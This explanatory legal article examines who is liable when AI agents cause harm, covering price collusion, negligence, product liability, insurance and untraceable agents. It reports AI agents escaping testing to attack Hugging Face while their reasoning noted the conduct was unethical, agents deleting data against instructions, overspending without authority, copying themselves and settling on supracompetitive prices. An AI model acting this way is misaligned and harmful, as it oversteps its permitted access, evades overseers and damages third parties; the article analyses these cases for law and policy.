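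Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said in a 2024 speech that optimising an algorithm to defraud the public is fraud, and that deploying an algorithm in knowing or reckless disregard of foreseeable risks could also lead to liability. Gensler expected the courts to work out some of the answers for truly unpredictable harm.

The EU and UK avoid much of this difficulty. Their market abuse rules count orders as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore fine a trader without proving that the trader intended to mislead, although criminal charges generally require more.

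### Pricing agents that settle on a high price

Two online shops sell the same dishwasher seal, and each tells its own AI agent to set whatever price earns the most. When one agent cuts its price, the other matches the cut within minutes, so neither shop gains customers. Both agents learn to leave the price at $15, although competition would have brought it down to $11.

Experiments suggest that this could happen. In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that fairly simple learning algorithms set prices above the competitive level without communicating. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later reported similar results with large language models.

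Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Supreme Court has long held that similar prices alone do not prove an agreement, because shops may lawfully watch and respond to each other's prices. A plaintiff needs further evidence, such as messages between the shops' managers or conduct that would make no sense for a shop acting alone.

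Recklessness cannot fill this gap, because a manager who understands the pattern and leaves the agent running has still not agreed to anything with the other shop. A duty to supervise does not help either, because close supervision would only confirm that the agent was responding to public prices.

The result could change if one agent sent the other a message offering to keep its price at $15 if the other did the same. Two programs can form a binding contract without human review, so a court could reasonably find that the agents had reached an agreement and attribute it to the shops. A criminal case would be harder to prove, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that criminal antitrust charges require intent.

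People who agree to fix prices are still liable if they use software to do it. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to agreeing with competitors to coordinate their prices using algorithms. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Las Vegas hotels did not break the Sherman Act merely by separately licensing the same pricing software.

New York has since made liability easier to establish for rents. Under a 2025 statute, landlords can be liable if they knowingly or recklessly follow recommendations from software that coordinates rents among them. The statute would not apply to two shops with separate agents, even if they dealt in housing.

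The FTC has somewhat wider powers, because section 5 also bans unfair methods of competition. But in *Du Pont v. FTC* (1984), a federal appeals court required evidence that a company had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason for its conduct. Each shop could answer that it was simply trying to earn more.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in March 2026 into whether hotel chains shared sensitive information through a data analytics provider, according to Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion*. The CMA has also warned that AI agents' behaviour could lead to collusive outcomes. Alex Stratakis, a competition lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks businesses may be responsible for their agents' conduct under competition law, as they are under consumer law. But the hotel investigation concerns alleged information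 sharing, so it may be of little help in judging agents that only watch public prices.

### Agents that break into other systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Anthropic has disclosed that a Claude model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

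The same problem arises under other laws. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, alleges that one agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Making a false report is generally a crime only if the person knows it is false.

Because the agents were running in OpenAI's own research environment, the question that decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*, who accessed the computer, is less of an obstacle under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the Act requires intentional access, so a prosecutor would have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter an outside system. Recklessness would not be enough, because the Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage only if they first gained access intentionally. It also doesn't allow anyone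 to sue under it for negligent software design.

California's equivalent, the CDAFA, requires a person to act "knowingly and without permission". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under the CDAFA in September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents began the intrusion on July 10. If this timeline is accurate, it is good evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger, but weaker evidence that it knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's computers.

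LASST also cites a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars developers and users of AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot escape liability just by blaming its agents. But LASST probably still has to prove knowledge, because knowledge is an element of the CDAFA claim, not a defence to it.

OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". LASST was not the victim of the attack, but claims it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the attack. LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. An order with that wording might not cover another accident.

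California's attorney general chose claims that avoid most of these problems. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state sued OpenAI on November 16 for public nuisance and unfair competition, seeking an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI intended the attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab faces.

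In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the defendants knew of the hazard when they created the nuisance. The state's evidence of knowledge looks strong. The complaint says OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that the agents had escaped. Ignoring or missing signs would support a claim that the company was careless, but the difference could decide a prosecution, because ignoring a known sign may be reckless while missing one is usually negligent.

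The European Commission is treating the incidents as a possible failure to manage risk. It sent both companies requests for information in October, and on December 6 Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual turnover for negligent as well as intentional violations, so the Commission would not have to prove that anyone wanted the agents to attack.

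The Act's exemption for research may be a bigger obstacle. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission could argue that the exemption should not apply once a test affects outside organisations. It has also looked into an earlier incident, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website in May (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German website*, 2026).

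### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should stop looking for a guilty mind in software, and they propose two substitutes. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or, where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Under either approach, the people and companies behind the program could be held liable for its conduct.

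Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the law uses subjective standards, which examine a defendant's state of mind, to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats had some understanding of the messages' threatening nature, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin reason that current AI programs have no such freedom to protect and that fear of the law cannot deter them from speaking.

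Under their proposal, a court could presume that the trading agent intended to cancel its orders because it did so every time. The court would then ask whether the user or developer should have monitored the agent or limited its cancellations. For the attack on Hugging Face, it would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions before testing agents that could hack.

The argument about freedom is incomplete because the penalty can fall on the user, and a user who could go to prison for an agent's trades may stop making lawful ones. Judges also can't read "intent to cancel" as if it meant "failure to take care", so legislatures would have to change many of the statutes. Objective standards are much easier to defend for damages, injunctions and civil fines than for imprisonment.

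They also leave room for argument about what was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, warns that developers may call a harm unforeseeable because the exact way it came about was new or obscure, and argues that this reasoning misplaces responsibility. That seems right for a test of hacking ability, where a developer can foresee that an agent might attack an outside system even if the developer can't predict which system or how.

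*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine, without making the system a legal person. This approach would give courts more flexibility than a general presumption but make the result harder to predict.

None of these approaches solves the pricing problem. Even if a court presumed that both shops' agents intended to keep prices high, the plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement.

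### Agents designed to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse to break the law. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that rigorously obey those duties, at least in high-stakes settings. They worry most about government, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. In one of their scenarios, a team of agents hacks a politician's self-driving campaign bus and steers it off a bridge, which a human might refuse to do if ordered.

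The proposal does not depend on legal personhood. The law already protects some entities that have few or no duties, such as young children, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it can also impose duties on an entity without rights. They compare an agent to a knife that could recognise a murder and retract its blade. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but it would be reasonable to require this one to retract.

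They also dispute Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI agents lack intentions. They argue that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring about a result, which software could have without feelings. Courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, the information it received and the reasoning it wrote down while working.

LASST's complaint, citing a report by the research nonprofit METR, says some agents' written reasoning showed that they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". O'Keefe and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its decision. Even if it were accurate, proof that the agents intended to break in would not prove that OpenAI intended it.

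The same evidence suggests that an agent can recognise a rule and break it anyway. OpenAI's published rules for its models had required compliance with applicable laws since at least February 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the attack does not show that agents cannot be designed to follow the law. But a regulator that required such a design would need a way to test whether an agent obeys the law when nobody is monitoring it.

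Another objection is that imposing duties on software could let its makers avoid blame. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users should have their own duty to ensure their agents follow the law, and that the proposal need not change ordinary liability rules.

The content of the law also limits what such agents could achieve. Kolt points out that existing law was not developed for superintelligent agents, and that agents may come to shape the rules that govern them. Some current rules are already hard for an agent to apply. An agent trying to obey the spoofing ban would have to determine whether it intended to cancel an order, which raises the dispute about machine intent again. A developer could give it a simpler rule, such as never placing an order that it plans to cancel. Antitrust law has no similar rule for the dishwasher seals. Each shop may lawfully match the other's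 price, so two agents that obeyed every law could still keep the price at $15.

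## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

When an AI agent causes harm, the victim can sue the user, the deployer or the developer for negligence, or sue the developer over a defective product. Some scholars argue that businesses should also be liable for their AI agents' mistakes, as they are for their employees', but that rule is poorly suited to software.

Suppose the agent in the repair errand orders the wrong door seal, the user fits it, and the dishwasher leaks. The water does $4,000 of damage to the user's floor and $6,000 to the ceiling of the neighbour below. The user chose to rely on an AI agent, but the neighbour had no say and may not know that an agent ordered the part.

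### Negligence by the user, deployer or developer

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach. The neighbour can easily show that the user owed a duty, because people must generally take reasonable care when their actions could cause physical harm to others. Breach is harder to prove. Letting software choose a $15 part isn't obviously careless, although running the dishwasher again after noticing a leak would be.

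*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that using an AI agent does not raise the standard of care for whoever deploys it. The deployer must choose an agent suited to the task and supervise it reasonably. How much supervision is reasonable depends partly on how burdensome it is. Under a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless to omit a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

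Suppose a repair company's agent orders parts, and one order in 1,000 causes a $10,000 flood. The expected loss is $10 per order, so the company would be careless to skip a human check that costs $2 per order and catches every mistake. If the check caught only one mistake in ten, it would prevent only $1 of expected loss per order, and the company could reasonably skip it.

Human checks also get worse with repetition, because people who see constant warnings start to ignore them (alert fatigue). Herbosch would slightly relax the standard of care for people who supervise routine tasks. Developers can reduce alert fatigue by asking for approval only when an action is expensive or hard to reverse.

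According to Herbosch, developers' main duties are to make reliable software and to give adequate instructions for using it. Neither duty requires perfection, so an agent that makes more mistakes than a competing one may still be a reasonable product if it is cheaper or available to more people. Reliability also has no single measure, because some errors do more harm than others. Rejecting too many suitable parts is a nuisance, but accepting unsuitable ones can cause floods.

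### Where negligence claims fail

A defendant is liable only for foreseeable harm. As with the attack on Hugging Face, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, so it isn't enough for a developer to argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's mistake. Herbosch thinks the kind of harm is generally foreseeable with current AI systems.

That view relies partly on AI systems being limited to specific tasks, and Herbosch accepts that greater autonomy could weaken it. Many agents now perform a wide range of tasks. But *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that deployers ought to know about published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and did irreversible damage. Each widely reported incident makes similar ones easier to foresee.

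Causation is a greater obstacle. The neighbour must show that careful development would more likely than not have prevented the flood, but even a well-made agent sometimes orders the wrong part. Suppose careless training raised the agent's error rate from 2% to 3%. Two of every three errors would have happened anyway, so the chance that carelessness caused this one is only one in three, and the claim fails. If the rate had risen from 2% to 5%, the chance would be 60%, and the claim would succeed.

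In medical malpractice cases, some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Herbosch suggests extending this approach to AI or making defendants disprove causation. If a court awarded damages in proportion to the probability of causation, the neighbour in the 3% example would receive a third of the loss, or $2,000.

Negligence law also gives limited protection against purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury or property damage. The flooded ceiling is property damage, but a user whose agent spends $900 on a dishwasher instead of $500 has lost only money. That user would usually have to sue for breach of contract, for a misleading statement, or under a consumer protection statute.

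### Does an employer's liability extend to software?

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful. The victim has to prove that the employee committed a wrong, such as negligence, and that the wrong was sufficiently connected to the job. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a deployer could not defend itself by showing that it had tested its agent thoroughly.

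Vicarious liability doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot breach a duty of care. Herbosch considers the discussion of vicarious liability for AI misplaced. Courts could still apply the rule by analogy, but they would have to decide when an agent was doing its job. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites an older test that excludes conduct if it differs in kind from what the employer authorised, falls far outside the permitted time or place, or is too little motivated by a wish to serve the employer. A court could compare an agent's instructions with its actions, but the part of the test about motive would be hard to apply to software.

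*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes deciding liability from the record of an agent's instructions and actions instead of its motives. In Yao's analogy, an agent that abandons the user's goal for one nobody gave it is like an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for a serious departure from the job. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Yao compares an agent that chooses its own means of pursuing the user's goal to an independent contractor, such as a builder who decides how to do a job. Clients are generally not liable for their contractors' wrongs.

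Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that amount and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for meetings should not authorise such a commitment, and that the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent had no spending limit and did not ask for confirmation.

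The comparison has a weakness, because a person harmed by a human contractor can sue the contractor, but no one can sue an AI agent. Yao makes the developer liable instead, which is a sensible policy but does not follow from the law on contractors. Heyneman's loss was also purely financial, so a negligence or product liability claim against the developer would face the usual limits on recovering such losses.

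A related rule covers negligent hiring, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes as the employer's own carelessness in choosing someone likely to cause harm. A company that buys an untested agent and gives it access to customers' homes or files is careless in much the same way, whether or not the agent counts as an employee.

### Kolt's objection to liability based on control

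The law distinguishes employees from contractors by whether the hirer can direct how they work. Kolt argues that this could create a perverse incentive, and quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". A repair company that reviewed every order would look like an employer and be liable for the flood, while a competitor that let the same agent run unsupervised would look like a contractor's client and avoid liability.

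Existing law partly answers this objection, because courts deciding whether someone is a legal agent consider whether the principal could exercise control as well as whether it did. A company that turned off an approval setting could not easily claim that it lacked control. But a company choosing between products still has the incentive, since it could buy an agent with no approval setting.

Kolt suggests asking who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A court or legislature could consider each party's access to safety test results, its ability to change how the agent works, and its technical and financial resources. For a consumer product such as Muse, these factors usually point to the developer. They might point to the deployer if it had modified an open model and removed its safeguards.

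Negligence law already gives weight to a defendant's ability to prevent harm. Financial resources are harder to justify as a reason for liability, because courts do not normally hold defendants liable for being wealthy. A legislature could address the problem more directly by requiring developers to carry insurance. Kolt also warns against automatically holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, because large developers might then leave specialised agents to smaller companies with less money to make them safe.

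### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and every company rejected him. Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. US anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action that other applicants over 40 could join.

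Frankfurt Kurnit sees the case against Workday as a sign that a vendor can be directly liable, alongside the business that uses its product. The alleged agent was the company Workday, not its software. Employers had allegedly handed Workday the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others, which human staff traditionally do. A company that only sold them a spreadsheet would not have taken over that job.

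*Mobley* therefore does not make an AI agent a legal agent. It would not help the neighbour with the flooded ceiling either, because it relies on the wording of discrimination statutes. It matters to developers whose products make decisions about jobs. These developers may also be bound by their customers' legal duties, and the victim does not have to show that the developer was careless.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

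In a product liability claim, the victim sues the developer or seller and must prove that a product defect caused injury or property damage. US law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is strictly liable for such a defect, however careful the maker was.

Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. Herbosch observes that the second test is very close to negligence. The neighbour could argue that the agent should have compared the seal's part number with the dishwasher's model number, a check that would have cost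 almost nothing.

The warning might be an on-screen message that the agent can choose incompatible parts. It would weaken a claim that the developer had hidden the risk, but it would not generally excuse a developer that could have adopted a reasonable, safer design. It also would not protect the neighbour, who never saw it.

Yao proposes a design standard for agents. Before an expensive, irreversible or legally important action, an agent should describe what it plans to do and get confirmation. It should also show how uncertain its advice is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a secure log. Judges could check whether a product has these features without understanding the underlying model. If the log is missing, Yao would let the court draw a conclusion against the company that controlled the log.

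Herbosch would go further and treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would often make developers strictly liable. No established case law supports this yet. The idea fits well if an agent learned from a catalogue with the wrong part numbers, because the developer intended to use correct ones. It fits less well if the data was correct and the model still made a mistake.

Herbosch's ideal system would generally make developers strictly liable to people who had not chosen to rely on AI, such as the neighbour. Deployers would take on more responsibility as they learned more about an agent's limits. When an agent also benefits people other than its customers, as a self-driving car does by reducing accidents, compulsory insurance or public subsidies could cover part of the harm.

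### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the service, its founders and Google. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued it could not be strictly liable because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

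On May 21, 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway held that Character.AI was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". This distinction should make product claims easier against agents than against chatbots, because an agent that orders a part without checking it has malfunctioned, and its developer would struggle to argue that the order is an idea or expression.

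The judge also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, because it had allegedly contributed technology and helped to build it into the service. Publishing similar technology would not have been enough. The ruling matters to companies that supply AI models for other companies' agents. These suppliers face a greater risk of liability if they help to design the finished product or if a defect in the model itself causes the harm.

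*Garcia* is an early ruling by one trial judge, and the parties settled before trial. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expects the ruling to encourage more lawsuits but warns that early wins may give plaintiffs false hope.

Even a strong claim is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is seeking a buyer. People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company generally have to share its remaining assets with other creditors. Future plaintiffs therefore have a practical reason to also sue a larger supplier, such as Google.

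### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy for harm it causes. The nonprofit LASST cites the statute in its lawsuit against OpenAI, and Frankfurt Kurnit expects other states to pass similar laws.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else's carelessness. In the flood example, the user could not escape liability by saying that the agent chose the seal, but could argue that an ordinary person would not have noticed the difference. Yao notes that the statute does not determine how the user and the developer should divide the loss.

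### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product, including cloud software. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An agent released earlier can come under the new rules if its developer substantially modifies it after that date, for example with a major update.

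The victim can sue the AI agent's manufacturer, which is normally its developer. The victim can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as the underlying AI model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after its release.

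The Directive's rules on evidence address the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside complex software. If a victim presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
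- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once the victim proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also usually escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

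These rules help with harms like the flood, but the Directive covers only some kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. They cannot claim for purely financial loss. A consumer whose agent pays €900 for a dishwasher instead of €500 therefore has no claim under the Directive, although overspending is one of the most likely ways for a purchasing agent to cause loss.

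The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove causation in negligence claims under national law. Some of those claims can cover purely financial loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Vendor caps and indemnities

Liability law determines whom the victim can sue, but contracts between the developer, the deployer and the user can shift the loss among them. A common clause caps the developer's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Under such a clause, a repair company that pays $200 a month for an agent could recover no more than $2,400 from the developer, however much damage the agent caused.

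Frankfurt Kurnit advise that businesses can ask vendors to indemnify them for an agent's unauthorised actions, meaning the vendor would cover the resulting losses. Vendors want to limit what they pay, so they may make human supervision of the agent a condition of the contract. If the repair company lets the agent run unsupervised, it may lose whatever protection the contract offered.

These clauses do not bind outsiders, so the neighbour can still sue the developer for the full $6,000. The developer may then be able to recover the money from the repair company under an indemnity. In the EU, a developer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to victims under the Product Liability Directive.

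### AI exclusions in insurance

Businesses usually buy general liability insurance to cover injuries, property damage and some other claims, including defamation. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, made optional exclusions for generative AI available to US insurers. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all these claims if they arise from generative AI, while a narrower one removes it only for defamation and similar harms. The exclusions apply to systems that produce text or code, so they probably include most agents built on language models.

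Insurers have reason to worry about false statements by AI agents. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's lawsuit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A small company whose agent posts a false accusation could face a similar claim with neither insurance nor Google's resources to cover it.

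Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI errors. A deployer should check whether such a policy covers an agent's actions or only its wrong answers, and whether it requires human approval for particular tasks. If an exclusion applies, the deployer still owes the same amount, but there is a greater risk that a victim who wins in court will not receive the money.

### An agent that deletes a plumber's records

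Suppose a repair company and a self-employed plumber both store files in an online folder that belongs to an apartment building. The company tells its AI agent to remove the company's old files, but the agent permanently deletes the entire folder. The plumber spends $30,000 rebuilding business records and cannot bill customers for $50,000 of completed work. A resident loses family photographs and spends $2,000 rescanning the prints. Neither victim has a contract with the company or the agent's developer.

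The company and the developer would struggle to argue that this kind of harm is unforeseeable. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, despite instructions not to make changes.

| Claim | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber against the repair company | Negligence, if the court treats the records as property or makes an exception for financial loss | National law on fault, which varies between countries |
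| Plumber against the developer | Negligence or product liability, with the same difficulty over financial loss | National law on fault, because the Directive does not cover professional data |
| Resident against the repair company | Negligence | National law on fault |
| Resident against the developer | Negligence or product liability | The Directive, without having to prove carelessness |

In the United States, the plumber's claim depends heavily on whether deleted records count as damaged property, and courts have disagreed about this. If the records don't count, the plumber may recover nothing. Suppose the court decides that they do, and the jury finds the company 60% responsible for the loss because it gave the agent access to everyone's files, the developer 20% responsible because the agent did not ask for confirmation, and the plumber 20% responsible for keeping no backup. Of the $80,000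 loss, the company owes $48,000, the developer owes $16,000, and the plumber bears the remaining $16,000. Some states would let the plumber collect the full $64,000 from either defendant.

If the company's contract with the developer requires it to indemnify the developer against outsiders' claims, the company must also cover the developer's $16,000, which brings its total to $64,000. Its general liability policy probably won't pay, even without an AI exclusion, because standard US policies have excluded the loss of electronic data since the early 2000s. The company would need a policy for cyber risks or professional errors. If it has no such policy and goes bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little and the developer has to pay its own share.

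In the EU, the resident has the easier claim. Deleting files that the company never asked the agent to touch looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The developer would owe the cost of scanning the photographs, unless the resident could have restored them from a free backup.

The plumber's much larger loss falls outside the Directive. French law allows claims for purely financial loss caused by someone's fault, so a plumber in France could sue both the company and the developer for carelessness. German negligence law generally requires damage to property or another protected right. German courts have treated deleting data as damage to the device that stored it, but this helps the plumber less when the data was stored on a server owned by a cloud provider.

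## What if nobody can be found behind the agent?

Attributing an AI agent's act to a person or company achieves little if the victim can't find the person or the company no longer exists. Courts have faced this problem before with anonymous websites and blockchain software. They have usually acted against people who kept some control over the software, or companies whose services it needed.

Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop for dishwasher parts. It charges 2,000 customers $15 each for door seals, never ships them, and moves the $30,000 to a cryptocurrency wallet. The website doesn't list an owner.

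### How the person can be missing

The deployer may be anonymous. In the United States, the customers can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to demand the deployer's name from the website's host or payment company. This works only if one of those companies verified the deployer's identity.

The deployer may instead have been a company that has since dissolved. People can generally sue a Delaware corporation for three years after it dissolves, and creditors can sometimes recover what it paid out to shareholders. A court can also "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding owners who abused the company form personally liable.

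If the deployer is abroad and runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the developer cannot switch off that copy. A US court can often claim jurisdiction over a foreigner who sells to Americans, and may allow customers who sue to serve the lawsuit by email. But those customers will collect nothing unless the deployer has assets in the US or a foreign court enforces the judgment.

An agent might also pay for its own servers with cryptocurrency it has earned. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 publication in which Anthropic reported that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Somebody must still have launched the first copy, and a court could hold that person liable if they did so carelessly. But after several years and many copies, investigators may be unable to trace the launch.

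It can also be hard to find the person behind an agent when the agent copies itself. *How to Count AIs* imagines a user who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

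If one company deployed all the copies, a court can hold it liable without knowing which copy acted. Assigning liability is harder when the copies worked for different people. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly and the victim could not tell whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove he had not caused the injury. That approach would suit two careless deployers, but not 10,000 users of the same product, most of whom did nothing wrong.

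### Ooki DAO: a lawsuit served through a chat box

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through software on a blockchain, usually by voting with digital tokens. In August 2021 a company called bZeroX handed a DAO its trading software, which let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected this to put the software beyond regulators' reach.

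The CFTC sued the group, by then called Ooki DAO, in 2022. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains that the agency asked to serve the lawsuit through a help chat box and a discussion forum on the DAO's website. Judge William Orrick found the service valid after two token holders had also received the lawsuit, according to CoinDesk's *CFTC Calls for Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO in Ongoing Lawsuit* (2023).

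Ooki DAO never responded to the lawsuit by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), so the CFTC won by default. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) notes that the Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", a term that includes associations. Judge Orrick held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, which the CFTC had defined as the token holders who voted on running the software. The order imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. It also required the website to be taken down, because the ban on further violations might not be effective otherwise.

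A company therefore can't count on escaping regulation by giving its AI agent to a crowd that votes on what the agent does. The voters may also be personally liable. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another federal judge in California let victims of a hack argue that the token holders were general partners, who can each be liable for all of a partnership's debts.

*Ooki DAO* still depends on human members. Token holders could vote to change the code or pause trading, whereas an agent that nobody votes on has no association behind it. The case is also a limited precedent because Orrick had to assume the CFTC's factual allegations were true. Service through a chat box might not work against the fake parts shop either. Orrick had evidence that Ooki DAO knew about the lawsuit, but the shop's agent might answer the message itself and tell nobody.

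### Tornado Cash: code that nobody can own

Tornado Cash is software that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and receive a password that lets them withdraw the same amount to a different wallet. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up control of the pools' smart contracts, the blockchain programs that handle deposits and withdrawals. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

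Six users of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service, sued the Treasury Department over its sanctions on the service. The sanctions statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett wrote for the Fifth Circuit that property must be capable of being owned. The court held that the smart contracts running the service's pools were not property because nobody could change them, remove them or stop others from using them. The contracts had kept working despite the sanctions, and Willett left it to Congress to update the statute.

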